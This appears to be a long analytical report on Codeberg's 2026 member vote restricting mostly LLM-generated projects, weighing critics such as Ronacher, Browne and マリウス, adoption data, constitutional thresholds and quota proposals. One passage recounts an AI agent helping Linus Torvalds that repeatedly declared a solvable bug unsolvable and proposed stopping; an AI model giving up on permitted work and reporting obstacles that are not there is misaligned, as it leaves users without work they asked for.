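Even マリウス conceded that holding an assembly was "more process than most platforms bother with". GitHub's users have no vote on its terms. SourceHut discussed its own restrictions with its community in a public thread before deciding on them, and found broad support along with some objections, but SourceHut (2026) stated that its staff made the decision. Codeberg, by contrast, gave its members a vote but did little to invite comments from other users.

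A better consultation might not have changed the outcome, and a majority can still decide badly, as Ronacher (2026) observed in *Codeberg Divides*. But better consultation would at least have let users raise practical objections, such as the missing definition of "mostly", while members could still act on them.

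## Armin Ronacher's essay "Codeberg Divides"

In "Codeberg Divides", a short essay dated 24 July, Armin Ronacher went beyond objecting to the lack of an early banner and asked how far developers can rely on a host whose members may vote to exclude their work.

Ronacher, who is based in Vienna, created Flask, a popular framework for building websites in the programming language Python. According to his *About Me* page, he also spent a decade working on Sentry, a service that reports software errors, and founded a company called Earendil. Earendil owns Pi, a coding agent that its developers use to write Pi itself. He therefore has a commercial interest in how code hosts treat such tools.

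Pi, whose developers use GitHub, would be hard to classify under Codeberg's informal guidelines. It is an LLM-written tool for using LLMs, a type of project that the guidelines list as possibly unwelcome. But it also has committed maintainers and many users, which count in a project's favour. In *Building Pi With Pi*, Ronacher (2026) counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outsiders in 90 days.

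### Why he wants a rival to GitHub

Before GitHub existed, Ronacher published free software on servers that he and a fellow programmer ran themselves, splitting the bills. The drawback, Ronacher (2026) recalled in *Before GitHub*, is that the files for some of his earliest projects are gone. Python's public package index still lists the projects, but the entries point to an old server of his that no longer provides the files. GitHub largely ended such losses. It kept even abandoned projects online with their issues and discussions, and became, almost by accident, a library of free software.

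By April 2026, Ronacher thought GitHub was slowly dying. He complained of outages, constant product changes, "Copilot AI noise" and a lack of leadership. He had "cringed" when Zig moved to Codeberg, because he had seen leaving GitHub as a symbolic act for small projects and people with strong views on software freedom. Then better-known projects began to leave. Ghostty's maintainer announced that the terminal program would leave GitHub, and Strudel and Tenacity moved to Codeberg.

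Ronacher welcomed having many code hosts but worried about losing bug reports, reviews and security notices. Git gives every contributor a full copy of the code, but these records usually exist only on the forge. He wanted projects to be easier to move, and he wanted a "public, boring, well-funded archive" that did not depend on any one company's whims.

These concerns help explain his disappointment in July. He wanted GitHub to face competition, preferably from associations as well as large companies, and as a European he cared about Codeberg in particular. Codeberg was the kind of rival he had hoped for, but it had just voted to exclude much of the work that people like him now do.

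### What he claimed, and what he revised

Ronacher's blog index says Codeberg drew "a democratic, but suboptimal line". He accepted that Codeberg was "entirely within its rights", but argued that a vote doesn't show that a decision is good, especially for people who already depend on the site. He wrote that a host should be predictable and "reasonably neutral" towards the open-source software on it, and that a democratic host "without a clear constitution" can be worse at this than a corporation. He found the AI clause vague and would have preferred either a complete ban on LLMs or rules against spam and excessive use of resources. He also thought the surrounding community was enforcing a stricter boundary than the one in the text, and that the free software movement was rejecting tools it could use against large corporations.

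Ronacher revised the essay soon after posting it. An early version began with Codeberg's right to decide, while the current one begins with what he needs from a host. He first asked for neutrality towards "legal Open Source software" and later dropped the word "legal". He had also written that democracy doesn't guarantee a wise decision, but in the current version a vote "says nothing about whether the decision is a good one".

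The first wording was easier to defend. Codeberg's members pay for the servers, so whether a hosting policy is good depends partly on what they want, and a vote is decent evidence of their wishes. It is much weaker evidence on practical questions, such as whether generated projects strain the servers, or on the interests of users who had no vote.

### Predictable and neutral infrastructure

Ronacher asked only for neutrality among open-source projects, which Codeberg can maintain while refusing proprietary ones. The AI clause is different because it excludes some openly licensed programs based on how people made them.

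Some programmers reply that a community cannot be neutral about AI. They argue that if it treats generated and hand-written code alike, people who cannot afford LLMs or refuse to use them will fall behind colleagues who produce more patches. This objection is serious within a single project, where contributors compete for the maintainers' attention. It is less convincing for a forge, because a generated program in one repository does not displace a hand-written one in another, and the two compete only for shared resources such as disks and build time.

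Companies have a mixed record on predictability. Ronacher's own complaints about GitHub describe an unpredictable host, though one that welcomes generated code. He also mentioned Google Code, which Google closed, as a warning against relying on one company. In *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, a programmer observed that nearly all of GitHub's rivals are built around decentralisation or a social mission, and wondered whether a "deliberately boring company" could fill the gap. Such a company might suit Ronacher well, but it could become less predictable if it were sold.

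Other developers are drawn to Codeberg mainly by its democracy. *Codeberg Is The Future*, by a European programmer who left GitHub, praises Codeberg for being democratically governed, non-profit and led by its own community. Codeberg members can propose reversing a rule they dislike, while GitHub's users can only complain or leave. Ronacher's claim still holds, because he wrote only that a democratic host can be worse if nothing limits what a majority may change. He implied that the remedy was a constitution.

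### What a constitution would contain

Ronacher did not describe a constitution. Codeberg's bylaws already commit it to supporting free software, but that purpose is too general to settle the dispute, since both sides believe they are defending free software. A more useful constitution would specify which kinds of free software the host promises to accept, and make that promise harder to change than an ordinary rule.

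German law offers a model. Unless an association's bylaws provide otherwise, the German Civil Code requires three quarters of the votes cast to amend them. The AI clause is in Codeberg's Terms of Use, so this requirement did not apply. Here is how the 358 yes votes would have fared under different thresholds:

| Threshold | Yes votes needed | Result with 358 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of yes and no votes | 252 | Passes |
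| Two thirds of yes and no votes | 335 | Passes |
| Three quarters of yes and no votes | 377 | Fails by 19 |
| More than half of all active members | About 516 | Fails by about 158 |

Whether a constitution would have stopped the clause would therefore have depended on the voting threshold chosen in advance. High thresholds also make it harder to change whatever the founders wrote, and Codeberg's founders could not have foreseen coding agents. A host that needed three quarters of the votes to react to a new kind of abuse might react too late.

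Procedural promises avoid that problem because they let the majority change course but give users time to adjust. SourceHut's *ToS changes and LLMs* (2026) contains several, although its rule on AI is much stricter than Codeberg's. SourceHut gave its usual two weeks' notice and ruled out retroactive enforcement, so a project with generated code in its past may stay if its future work follows the new terms. Projects that must leave have no fixed deadline and can ask for help with moving. Codeberg offered similar patience, but only in its blog post. A constitution could make such patience a right, and also guarantee written reasons and an appeal when a moderator removes a project.

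### A vague rule or a strict one

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "Do not exceed 50 km/h" is a rule, which drivers can apply in advance. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, which suits unusual cases better, but a driver may learn only afterwards what a court considers reasonable. The AI clause reads like a rule, but Codeberg's informal guidelines turn it into a standard.

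Ronacher's first complaint was that he "could not assign authorship percentages" to his recent projects. Less than a year earlier, he had estimated AI's share of one project, an infrastructure component at his new company. The blogger Willison (2025), in *Armin Ronacher*, quoted him as saying that AI had written "north of 90%" of its code. The clause's only test is whether a project is *mostly* generated, so that component would fail whatever the exact figure.

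An LLM's share of the authorship is hard to determine when a person and the LLM keep reworking each other's output. In a prose experiment described in *Interpreting Pangram*, Ronacher (2026) had an LLM write a short text, then reworded it by hand until no sentence was the same. The wording was his, but most of the structure still came from the LLM, so its share depends on how much one counts wording and structure. Code raises the same problem when an agent designs a program and a person rewrites its functions.

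Whether the vagueness does harm depends on the project. The owner of a small generated script is better off with a vague clause and lenient moderators than with a strict ban. Someone choosing a home for the next ten years has more to lose. Suppose moving a young project takes 10 hours of work, and moving it three years later, with more users and links, takes 100. If only time mattered, the owner should move now if the chance of a later removal is above 10%. Codeberg's community is also valuable, so the real threshold is higher, but a promise of leniency may still not be enough to keep a careful maintainer.

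A total ban would spare that maintainer the guesswork by removing the option to stay. It would also exclude people who generate one function in twenty, whom the present clause leaves alone. That conflicts with Ronacher's closing wish that Codeberg host "the Open Source software of tomorrow". His preference makes more sense as a demand that the rule openly target what Codeberg's members object to, whether that is LLMs as such or waste. The clause may have passed partly because it did neither, so members with either objection could support it.

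Stricter wording does not remove the host's discretion either. SourceHut judges possible violations case by case, is open to exceptions and relies on its users' honesty. Its users have a clearer idea of what the host wants than Codeberg's users do, but they also have to wait to see how it treats a borderline case.

Ronacher's other option, rules against spam and excessive use, resembles what Pi's maintainers already do. They automatically close every issue and pull request from a new contributor, whether or not the contributor used an LLM, then reopen the ones that look worthwhile. They eventually merged 60 of the 714 pull requests they had closed this way, about 8%.

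His reasons for supporting it are close to Codeberg's. In May he complained of confident but inaccurate bug reports written by LLMs and of projects with "a temporary audience of one". He wrote that open source needs "more collaboration, not more isolated work with a machine". Ronacher differed from Codeberg on the remedy because he blamed careless behaviour and wanted each project to control it. Pi's gate protects its maintainers' time, but it doesn't save disk space on a forge or keep out large numbers of abandoned programs, so Codeberg would need other rules for those problems.

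### The harder boundary around the text

Ronacher was worried about the community around the rule as well as the rule's wording. Judging by the tone of the discussion, he thought the community already drew "a much harder boundary than the text does". He gave no examples in July, but he had described the pattern a month earlier in *Communities of Not* (Ronacher, 2026). He wrote that groups that form around refusing something can come to treat other people's choices as betrayal. A "mob" against rsync, a long-established program for copying files, had prompted him to write it. He considered resistance to LLMs legitimate, but not the pile-ons.

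Angry comments are poor evidence of how moderators will decide, but they and the false accusations that Codeberg described can make a forge unpleasant for someone whose project follows the rules. SourceHut promised to act against users who shame or harass others over past AI use. Codeberg's announcement made no such promise, though one would have answered this part of the essay without any change to the ban.

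### Why he expected the centre to leave

The essay's main prediction is that "the center will leave". The phrase links to *The Center Has a Bias* (Ronacher, 2026), where he explained that he meant people who have used coding agents enough to form a measured opinion, rather than people halfway between enthusiasm and refusal who use them a little. He thought this takes weeks of serious use, long enough to get past both the first disappointment and the early excitement. People who make that effort may end up highly critical, but to someone who rejects AI they look like enthusiasts, because they too use agents every day.

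Applied to Codeberg, the argument is that the clause catches careful critics along with careless enthusiasts, because it sorts projects by how much code an LLM wrote, and someone testing agents seriously will produce a lot of generated code. By the same argument, if the critics move elsewhere, fewer people with first-hand experience will remain to vote at the next assembly, and the clause will become harder to reverse.

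Ronacher's account of the centre depends partly on how he defines it. His definition leaves out people who know enough about the effects of AI tools without using them, such as an administrator who watches generated projects fill a disk. He conceded that people who never try a technology sometimes see its problems first, citing cryptocurrency. The AI clause also permits partial use of agents, which leaves room for a good deal of engagement.

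Early reactions do not settle whether Ronacher's prediction is right. Helium withdrew its mirrors, as he would have expected, but マリウス planned to leave over procedure, and Theo Browne said he would join the association. Browne's response suggests a weakness in the prediction, because a cheap vote gives dissatisfied users a reason to stay and fight.

### Taking power from large corporations

Ronacher's most ambitious claim was that LLMs, "if used well", can help free software "reclaim control and take power away from large corporations". He did not explain how, but the most likely way is that agents let a few volunteers build free replacements for commercial products that once needed a large staff. In the Software Freedom Conservancy discussion, one participant described a similar approach as using "the tools of the oppressor against the oppressor". Programmers did this in the 1980s, when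 they wrote much of the free GNU system on proprietary versions of Unix.

Once GNU's tools were ready, though, their authors could stop using the proprietary ones. If people can maintain a project only with a commercial coding agent, they have to keep paying for the agent. Ronacher made much the same point seven weeks after the essay, in a post titled "P(doom)". He wrote that AI had brought software companies "a new tax" payable to model providers, and that the public was having to buy back the benefits of its own data from a few powerful labs. He put his hopes in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and credited Chinese labs with "leveling the playing field".

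The two texts are consistent if the July claim is about open-weight models, or about a future in which they are good enough. Hong Minhee, quoted in *Histomat of F/OSS*, was willing to let companies train LLMs on free code but objected when the resulting models became their exclusive property. Codeberg's clause treats a program written with a freely available model on the developer's own computer the same as one written with Claude, even though the developer using the local model pays nothing to the companies that Codeberg criticised.

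## Developers who work with coding agents and feel excluded

Ronacher owns a company and keeps his coding agent on GitHub, so he doesn't need Codeberg. The AI clause matters more to less established developers who let an agent write most of their code and had hoped to publish it on a non-commercial host. Some of them share Codeberg's dislike of GitHub and resent a rule that treats their work like spam.

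### How the person and the agent divide the work

A developer who works with a coding agent decides what the program should do and how its parts fit together, and leaves the coding to the agent. The developer then reads the changes, tries the program and asks the agent for corrections, often many times a day. Standing instructions, such as which tests to run before finishing, go into a file in the repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

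Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and Git, described such a session in August 2026. He was hunting a bug in a Linux graphics driver and left much of the "grunt-work" to an AI. The AI told him several times that the problem was unsolvable and that they should just write a report. Torvalds kept pushing, and it kept adding debugging code and analysing the results until they had a fix. He then let it write the description of the change, as he explained in a note that Willison reproduced. Torvalds's main contribution was his refusal to give up, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

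Other developers let agents work more independently. A Git commit, which records a set of changes, can name an agent as its author, or name a person as its author and an agent as a helper. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, counted both kinds in the GitHub repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. Agents authored about 0.4% of commits in both August 2025 and July 2026, while commits in which a person declared an agent's help rose from 0.08% to 4.9%. Almost all the growth in declared agent use in these established projects therefore came from commits under a person's name, though that doesn't prove the person read the code.

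### How common this has become

Coding agents are far more common in new projects than in old ones. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) found traces of them in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects. The traces were instruction files for agents, and commits or pull requests that named one. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis for projects begun after late August 2025 and found traces in almost three quarters of them. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives a more recent figure, based on a sample of the newest public pull requests on GitHub at the end of November.

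| Sample | Date of count | Visible agent use |
|---|---|---|
| 12,794 new projects (Robbes and colleagues) | April 2026 | 72–76% of projects |
| 127,670 older projects (Robbes and colleagues) | April 2026 | 26–33% of projects |
| Commits to heavily used packages (Nesbitt) | July 2026 | 5.3% of commits |
| 1,990 recent pull requests (Amplifying) | November 2026 | 17.8% of pull requests |

A trace of an agent in a project doesn't mean that the agent wrote most of it. Among the new projects that used agents, the median share of commits with an agent's mark was close to 30%, and in the top quarter it was about 75% or more. Agents therefore contributed to most of the commits in between a quarter and a half of these projects. This is only a rough guide to how many would break Codeberg's rule, because commits vary greatly in size.

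The true share is probably higher, because developers can easily turn the marks off. Supposedly human commits added a median of 29 lines in the new projects, against 10 in the older ones. Robbes and colleagues thought it implausible that people had suddenly begun to write so much more, and suspected that unmarked agents were responsible. But they studied only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, which may over-represent projects that use agents, because agents produce commits quickly.

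All these figures come from GitHub. Agent use is probably lower on Codeberg, which attracts people who want to avoid AI. But most of the active new projects that a forge might hope to draw away from GitHub already use agents.

It is harder to find out how many of these developers check the code. Amplifying sampled 268 agent pull requests that established repositories had merged and found that someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. That is a poor record for projects with several maintainers, but it is weak evidence about people who work alone, because a lone developer who reads every line before merging still counts as having no reviewer.

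### Why a careful project breaks the rule

Suppose a developer spends three months on a 10,000-line backup program. An agent writes 9,000 of the lines. The developer writes the rest, designs the file format, reads all the code and tests the program by restoring files on several computers. The project still breaks the AI clause because it is mostly generated and, as Borisov noticed, the clause makes no exception for reviewed code.

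If the developer then rewrites 2,000 of the agent's lines, the generated share falls to 70%. Getting it down to half would mean replacing another 2,000 lines of working code by hand, with no benefit to users. Meanwhile, a programmer complies with the clause if they write 60% of a similar program, paste in generated code for the rest without reading it, and never test the program.

Codeberg's informal guidelines are lenient towards small experiments, active communities and projects that predate LLMs, but the backup program doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. A project begun in 2026 can't predate LLMs, however well its developer maintains it. It can still gain a community, but developers usually publish a program in order to find one. Until then, whether the program can stay depends on whether a moderator sees it as a side project or as one "written and maintained with heavy use of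 LLMs", which Codeberg says may no longer be welcome. A sensible moderator might well give it time, but the guidelines protect established projects much better than new ones, and agents are most common in new projects.

### Theo Browne's case

Browne had the most obvious reason to feel let down, because he had donated to Codeberg and urged his viewers to follow him there. This report takes his arguments from *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, a machine-made summary of his video "Codeberg, are you serious?!?", so the details and emphasis may differ from his own.

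According to the summary, Browne supported the promise not to train AI on users' code and accepted limits on projects that use far more storage and build time than the people behind them could justify. He would have backed restrictions and donated more if Codeberg had opened its announcement with how much of its build time went to generated projects without users. He dismissed most of the rest as performative politics.

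Codeberg's announcement contained no such figure. Browne was therefore willing to accept the most practical part of Codeberg's case, and Codeberg could have persuaded him with data that only it can collect.

Browne also used Codeberg's remarks about trust to argue against it. He argued that if people can no longer tell an expert's project from an LLM's, the two must have become similar in quality, and that if contributors hide their use of LLMs, they do so because of hostile announcements like Codeberg's. The first argument doesn't follow, because a program can look professional and still lose data in a situation that nobody tested. Codeberg was complaining that readers can no longer judge from the outside whether a person has checked a project. The second argument is plausible, at least for contributors who would otherwise be open about using LLMs.

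He offered his own work as evidence that AI doesn't only produce throwaway programs. He had used it to build a tool for working with coding agents and a free, self-hosted alternative to the video-review service Frame.io. These programs are good counterexamples to Codeberg's picture of single-use software if other people use and improve them. The coding-agent tool might still be unwelcome there because it is an LLM-written tool for using LLMs.

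Browne said that he would have voted for the ban a year earlier, but that Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had changed his mind. This suggests that a rule based on the poor quality of generated code could soon become outdated. Codeberg's argument about collaboration is less affected, because better models make it easier to generate a private tool instead of improving a shared one.

Browne's comparison with Apple is weaker. He complained that Codeberg now restricts what he may publish more than Apple's App Store does. But Codeberg never accepted proprietary programs, which make up most of the App Store, and he had moved to Codeberg despite that restriction.

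### Developers who work alone

Codeberg mocked "vibe coders" for building as if they had a team. マリウス, the blogger who regretted moving to Codeberg, found this out of touch because most free-software developers work alone and hear from users mainly about feature requests and bugs. Commenters on the blogger's essay added that much technology depends on programs with essentially one contributor, such as the compression tool xz and the encryption program GnuPG.

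For a developer who works alone, an agent can do work that no volunteer has offered to do, such as writing tests, updating the program for a new operating system or tracing an obscure bug. A company can assign an employee to these jobs, and a large project may find a contributor, but an unpaid maintainer with two free evenings a week often has to leave them undone. It is therefore reasonable to think that agents make the biggest difference to people who work alone, and that a rule against mostly generated projects hurts them the most.

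Adoption figures give this argument only limited support. Among the new projects that Robbes and colleagues examined, files with traces of agents were least common in projects with the fewest contributors (55%), compared with 64% in projects with a few more contributors and 59% in those with the most. Lone developers do not rely on agents more often than teams do, though they may gain more from each use, which these figures do not measure.

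Codeberg's supporters can also point out that the examples are old programs, which its guidelines would leave alone. An agent reduces a lone maintainer's work but doesn't give the project a second person who understands it. If the maintainer loses interest, the users are left with more code and still nobody to look after it. One commenter objected to マリウス's description of users, arguing that reporting a bug is a contribution. If Codeberg's moderators agree, a lone developer with a dozen active bug reporters could claim to have a community, and the guidelines would protect many more projects.

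### Hong Minhee's plan to reclaim LLMs

Hong Minhee, a free-software programmer, shares much of Codeberg's anger at AI companies but thinks free software should set conditions for them instead of withdrawing from them. Hong made this argument in *Histomat of F/OSS*, written in January 2026, six months before the vote. It was a reply to a developer called algernon, who wanted programmers to block crawlers, leave GitHub and shun people who use LLMs.

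The model is copyleft, a form of licensing that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share it under the same terms. Hong pointed out that its authors have repeatedly closed loopholes. Some manufacturers published their source code but locked their devices against modified versions, so version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, required them to let users install those versions. A related licence, the AGPL, applied the sharing requirement to online services, because companies had avoided the GPL by running programs on their servers without distributing them.

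Hong proposed a "training copyleft" to close the next loophole. Companies could train models on code under this licence, but would have to:

- release the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, under a compatible copyleft licence;
- document the training data;
- apply the same terms to any model they derive from it;
- release the weights even if they only offer the model as an online service.

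A licence can impose these conditions only if the company needs permission. Hong conceded that a competent lawyer could argue that training creates no derived work, and algernon built on this in a reply to Hong. If companies successfully claim that they take nothing protected by copyright, they can ignore the licence. This is the plan's most serious weakness, and better drafting cannot fix it. Courts or legislators would have to decide that training needs permission.

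They also disagreed about whether withdrawal still works. Hong thought the large companies already had the code they needed, so blocking crawlers now would mainly hurt open models. algernon replied that Anthropic's crawler alone still sent more than three million requests a day to their small sites, and that Anthropic would hardly do this if it already had everything. algernon also said that freeing the weights would not reduce models' energy use, and that nobody can reproduce a model without its training data. Hong's licence would require a description of that data but not its release.

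The plan doesn't depend entirely on new licences, because fully open models already exist. A blogger named one, Apertus, a multilingual LLM from the Swiss university ETH, in a post that endorsed Hong's essay and shared its title, *Histomat of F/OSS*. A forge that followed Hong could encourage developers to use such models while remaining hostile to proprietary ones. Codeberg's members ruled this out in principle with their other AI motion, which rejects LLMs regardless of who owns them.

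Hong also warned against shunning people who use AI, asking, "Where exactly is the line, and who decides?" Codeberg has since banned projects that are mostly AI-generated and left its moderators to decide what counts as "mostly".

### Torvalds and the purpose of free software

Critics of the ban often cite Torvalds, as Browne did. In a mid-July message to a Linux mailing list, Torvalds wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who objected could copy the code and start their own version, or "just walk away". He called AI clearly useful but admitted that it could be a painful tool for maintainers. He said nobody had to use it, but he would ignore people who tried to stop others from using it.

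Torvalds wrote this before Codeberg's vote had closed. The discussion was about Sashiko, an AI system that reviews changes to Linux, according to PC Gamer's *It's not like natural intelligence is always all that great either*. He was replying to a Google engineer who had called the Software Freedom Conservancy's new advice on AI "anti-LLM in general", as HotHardware's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds To Anti-AI Devs* reported. His message is good evidence that a leading maintainer finds these tools useful, but it doesn't address whether a charity should host other people's generated programs.

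Torvalds also settled the question much as Codeberg did. He told people who dislike his project's policy to leave, and Codeberg's defenders tell its critics the same. Anyone who thinks Torvalds was entitled to do that but Codeberg's members were not needs to explain the difference, perhaps by arguing that a forge has duties to its users that a single project does not.

Codeberg and Torvalds disagree more deeply about what free software is for. Torvalds wrote that Linux developers work in the open because it produces better technology, and that the social side is a welcome "side benefit". By that reasoning, a well-tested program is a gain even if an agent wrote it for one person. Codeberg sees collaboration as the purpose of free software, so in its view such a program adds little until other people join in.

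In practice, Codeberg's rule would barely affect Linus Torvalds. Linux has a huge community and decades of history. In January he said he had vibe-coded a small Python program that displays audio samples for a guitar-pedal hobby project. Codeberg expects to tolerate that kind of experiment. SourceHut is stricter. It will host Linux contributors' own working copies, but says it would be unsuitable as the main home of Linux because the project is too permissive about LLMs.

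### What exclusion means in practice

There is no publicly known case of Codeberg removing a project under the AI clause. Most developers who say they are "excluded" mean that they would be breaking the terms by staying, even if nobody enforces the clause.

Codeberg doesn't plan to scan for generated code, so some developers who work with coding agents will carry on as before. Others won't want to knowingly break a site's rules, and will leave or never join. The ban is therefore most effective at excluding people who read the terms and take them seriously, who are probably also more likely to read their agent's code. SourceHut relies on honesty too, but it warns that it will suspend the accounts of people who lie about using AI. Codeberg's announcement mentions no penalty for hiding it.

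Developers who leave can still use GitHub or run Forgejo themselves, and a young project with few users loses little by moving. SourceHut would also exclude most of them, though it allows developers to ask an LLM to review code they write themselves.

The rule also affects who feels welcome. In the forum thread *Haskell on Codeberg*, a programmer invited others to move their projects in the Haskell programming language to Codeberg, but warned that its "policy against LLMs" made it unsuitable for some. Several people welcomed the idea, and the maintainers of GHCup, a tool for installing Haskell, moved their project. The warning was friendly, but it left out the word "mostly". A developer who uses an LLM for an occasional function could easily conclude that Codeberg doesn't want them, although the rule permits their project.

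Elsewhere, some responses have been much less friendly. When the Software Freedom Conservancy advised projects not to shun contributors who use LLMs, one person replied that they would keep shunning them because it was "very cool, fun and correct". Others called the advice an accommodation to fascism. Bradley Kuhn, who helped write it, compared these reactions to how free-software activists once treated users of Apple and Microsoft products, which he thought had driven people away. These critics were not speaking for Codeberg, and its moderators may be far more patient. But developers deciding where to spend the next few years will also consider how other users are likely to treat them.

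The Conservancy's advice distinguishes between refusing a contribution and condemning the person who sent it. It asks projects to support people who reject LLMs, and it lets them turn away generated code with a polite standard reply. Codeberg could have refused whole projects just as politely, without phrases such as "ghost projects" and "LLM-extrusions". According to the summary, Browne's harshest criticism was of the proposal's tone.

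## The demand for a neutral host, and quotas instead of a ban

Some opponents of the AI clause don't want to use AI themselves. マリウス, the blogger who codes by hand, published "I Regret Migrating to Codeberg" on 23 July, the day after voting closed, and objected to the cryptocurrency clause more than the AI clause. マリウス was leaving because Codeberg had not consulted its users, but spent most of the essay arguing more broadly that a host for free software should not decide which kinds of free software are good. They also proposed a way to deal with generated projects without banning them.

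### The case for a neutral host

マリウス had left GitHub only a few months earlier. They found its web interface slow, had heard of arbitrary account bans, and thought Microsoft had gained too much power by hosting so much of the world's software. Codeberg seemed to be a reputable host for free software, outside any large company's control.

Their first argument builds on their complaint that Codeberg misunderstands people who work alone. They wrote that a personal project has only ever needed a working build, ideally a licence, and maybe a README (a short file that explains the program). None of the small tools they had released over several decades had a community in Codeberg's sense. This is a good objection, because if most hand-written projects have no community either, the lack of one is a poor reason to single out generated projects.

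They were less convincing when they called Codeberg hypocritical. Forgejo began as a fork (an independently developed copy) of Gitea, another free forge program, and took over contributors whom Gitea had spent almost six years attracting. マリウス thought this left Codeberg in no position to lecture others about community. But free licences exist partly to allow forks, and a group that keeps developing a program together is an example of the collaboration Codeberg praised.

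Their second argument was that banning a category is "closer to censorship than it might seem". They wrote that a host that does this no longer judges code by whether it is legal, functional or useful, but by whether it fits the host's own position. Codeberg never judged code by those criteria alone, since it refuses even useful proprietary programs. With the AI clause, it gave up the narrower neutrality among free programs that Ronacher wanted. A licence is also easier to check than how a program was written, and it determines what users may do with the program.

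"Censorship" is too strong a word for a rule that leaves people free to publish the same code on another site. The word also fits the cryptocurrency clause better than the AI clause, because マリウス objected to bans on anything that "harms the reputation" of the host, and that reason appears only in the cryptocurrency clause.

### Whether one ban leads to another

マリウス warned that such bans follow a pattern in which a real problem appears, people blame an unpopular category, and the host bans the category without fixing the problem. The ban then becomes a precedent for the next one. マリウス added that users who applauded the first ban "rarely get asked about the second one".

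This claim can't yet be tested on Codeberg's record, because its two proposals appeared three days apart and went to the same assembly, so neither could serve as a precedent for the other. SourceHut has a longer record. In *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*, DeVault (2022) gave cryptocurrency and blockchain projects two months to leave, blaming them for fraud, exploiting people in financial difficulty, wasting energy and harming SourceHut's reputation. DeVault conceded that the idea of blockchain might be useful, but included blockchain projects "for the time being". Their owners could ask for permission to stay or appeal against a removal.

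Less than four years later, SourceHut restricted LLMs as well. It had then banned two categories, as the argument predicts, but the first ban may not have caused the second. SourceHut's 2026 announcement didn't mention the cryptocurrency ban, and it repeated two of the earlier concerns, energy use and inequality. The simplest explanation is that people with the same values disliked both technologies.

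The first ban could still have made the second easier. Users who objected to it in 2022 had plenty of time to leave before SourceHut discussed LLMs with its community in 2026. Nobody knows how many left for this reason, but their absence may have contributed to the broad support SourceHut found.

The pattern also has limits. SourceHut wrote that it holds firm views on many issues, such as Palestine, that need not shape its policies. It said a rule on Palestine would stir up controversy and create work without helping anyone, and that its staff don't know enough to write a wise one. They felt qualified to judge AI because it affects software development, which they know well. SourceHut set this limit itself and could move it, but its position shows that a host can ban two categories without wanting to ban everything it dislikes. At Codeberg, any further ban would need another vote, so at least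 the active members would have a say.

The precedent argument is stronger when applied to several hosts together. In 2022 DeVault suggested Codeberg as a place for the unwanted cryptocurrency projects. A project that took this advice may now have to move again, depending on how strictly Codeberg reads its new clause. Developers of unpopular software therefore have reason to doubt that the next non-commercial host will keep hosting their work, even if no single host is moving towards banning everything.

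### How the quota proposal would work

マリウス accepted that generated projects strain servers, produce unmanageable numbers of poor bug reports and pull requests, and raise questions about copyright. But they thought Codeberg's main complaint was about resources, and proposed treating it as a resource problem:

1. Authors tick a box if their repository contains LLM-generated code or relates to cryptocurrency.
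2. Codeberg moves the declared repositories to a separate tier of servers with fewer resources.
3. The tier has its own quotas, and authors may have to pay for what they use.
4. Each declared repository displays a notice that Codeberg is not responsible for its quality. The notice could add that Codeberg disapproves of LLMs or cryptocurrencies.
5. Codeberg immediately and permanently bans anyone it catches making a false declaration.

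The proposal has clear advantages over a ban. Generated projects could stay online, and the burden would fall on the people who use a lot of resources. If Codeberg misjudged a borderline project that its author had declared, the author would lose some disk space rather than the project's hosting. The notice would also help visitors, because the AI clause allows a project to be 40% generated without any sign of it on the page.

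However, the proposal also needs a definition of generated code, and マリウス's covers more projects than Codeberg's. A repository "contains" LLM-generated code if even one function came from an LLM, so the proposal would move it to the restricted tier, while Codeberg would leave it alone. Between a quarter and a third of older GitHub projects show traces of coding agents, so the tier could fill up with well-maintained software that doesn't waste resources. Limiting the tier to projects that are *mostly* generated would avoid this, but the proposal would then depend on the word "mostly", which Codeberg left undefined.

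The penalty would also be harsh on honest mistakes. A maintainer who unknowingly accepts a generated pull request has made a false declaration, whereas Codeberg's informal guidelines protect that maintainer. マリウス noted that telling the truth would cost nothing "at least at first". Once quotas and fees applied, authors would have a reason to leave the box empty, and moderators would have to investigate them much as they would under the ban. (The essay also describes Codeberg's ban as permanent and immediate, although Codeberg had said that nobody needed to move right away.)

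This would not make Codeberg neutral either. Two programs with the same size and build time would get different service depending on how their developers wrote them. Cryptocurrency projects would also go to the restricted tier, although マリウス gave no evidence that they use unusual amounts of storage or computing time. A host concerned only with resources would set the same limits for everyone.

### The quotas Codeberg already has

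Codeberg already has limits of that kind. Its members approved storage quotas in May 2023, but Codeberg couldn't apply them until Forgejo gained the necessary feature. It planned to phase them in from 16 May 2025. Besides the 750 MiB for Git repositories, each user or organisation gets 1.5 GiB for packages, releases and other files by default. People who exceed the limits without an exception can't upload more.

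A restricted tier would therefore not require much new software. According to Forgejo's documentation, administrators can define a "quota group" with separate limits for code, packages and the files that automatic builds produce. But Codeberg counts storage per user or organisation, while マリウス wanted a label on each repository, so a developer with one hand-written and one generated project might have to keep them under separate accounts. Storage quotas also don't limit build time, for which Codeberg has a separate request procedure.

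The work of running the tier is a bigger obstacle. Codeberg said that reviewing requests and managing exceptions was the main thing holding up its quotas, and described its procedure as "hardly scalable". Suppose 1% of its 300,000 repositories ended up in the new tier and the owners of one in ten asked for more space. At 20 minutes each, those 300 requests would take volunteers and staff 100 hours, not counting time spent investigating false declarations. A ban also creates work, but moderators can choose how many projects to pursue.

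Fees would go against Codeberg's refusal to sell exceptions. The association explained in *More power for you*, published in October 2024, that it believes in relying on donations. Its two part-time employees would also have to send invoices and settle disputes. The quotas in マリウス's proposal fit Codeberg's existing practice much better than the fees.

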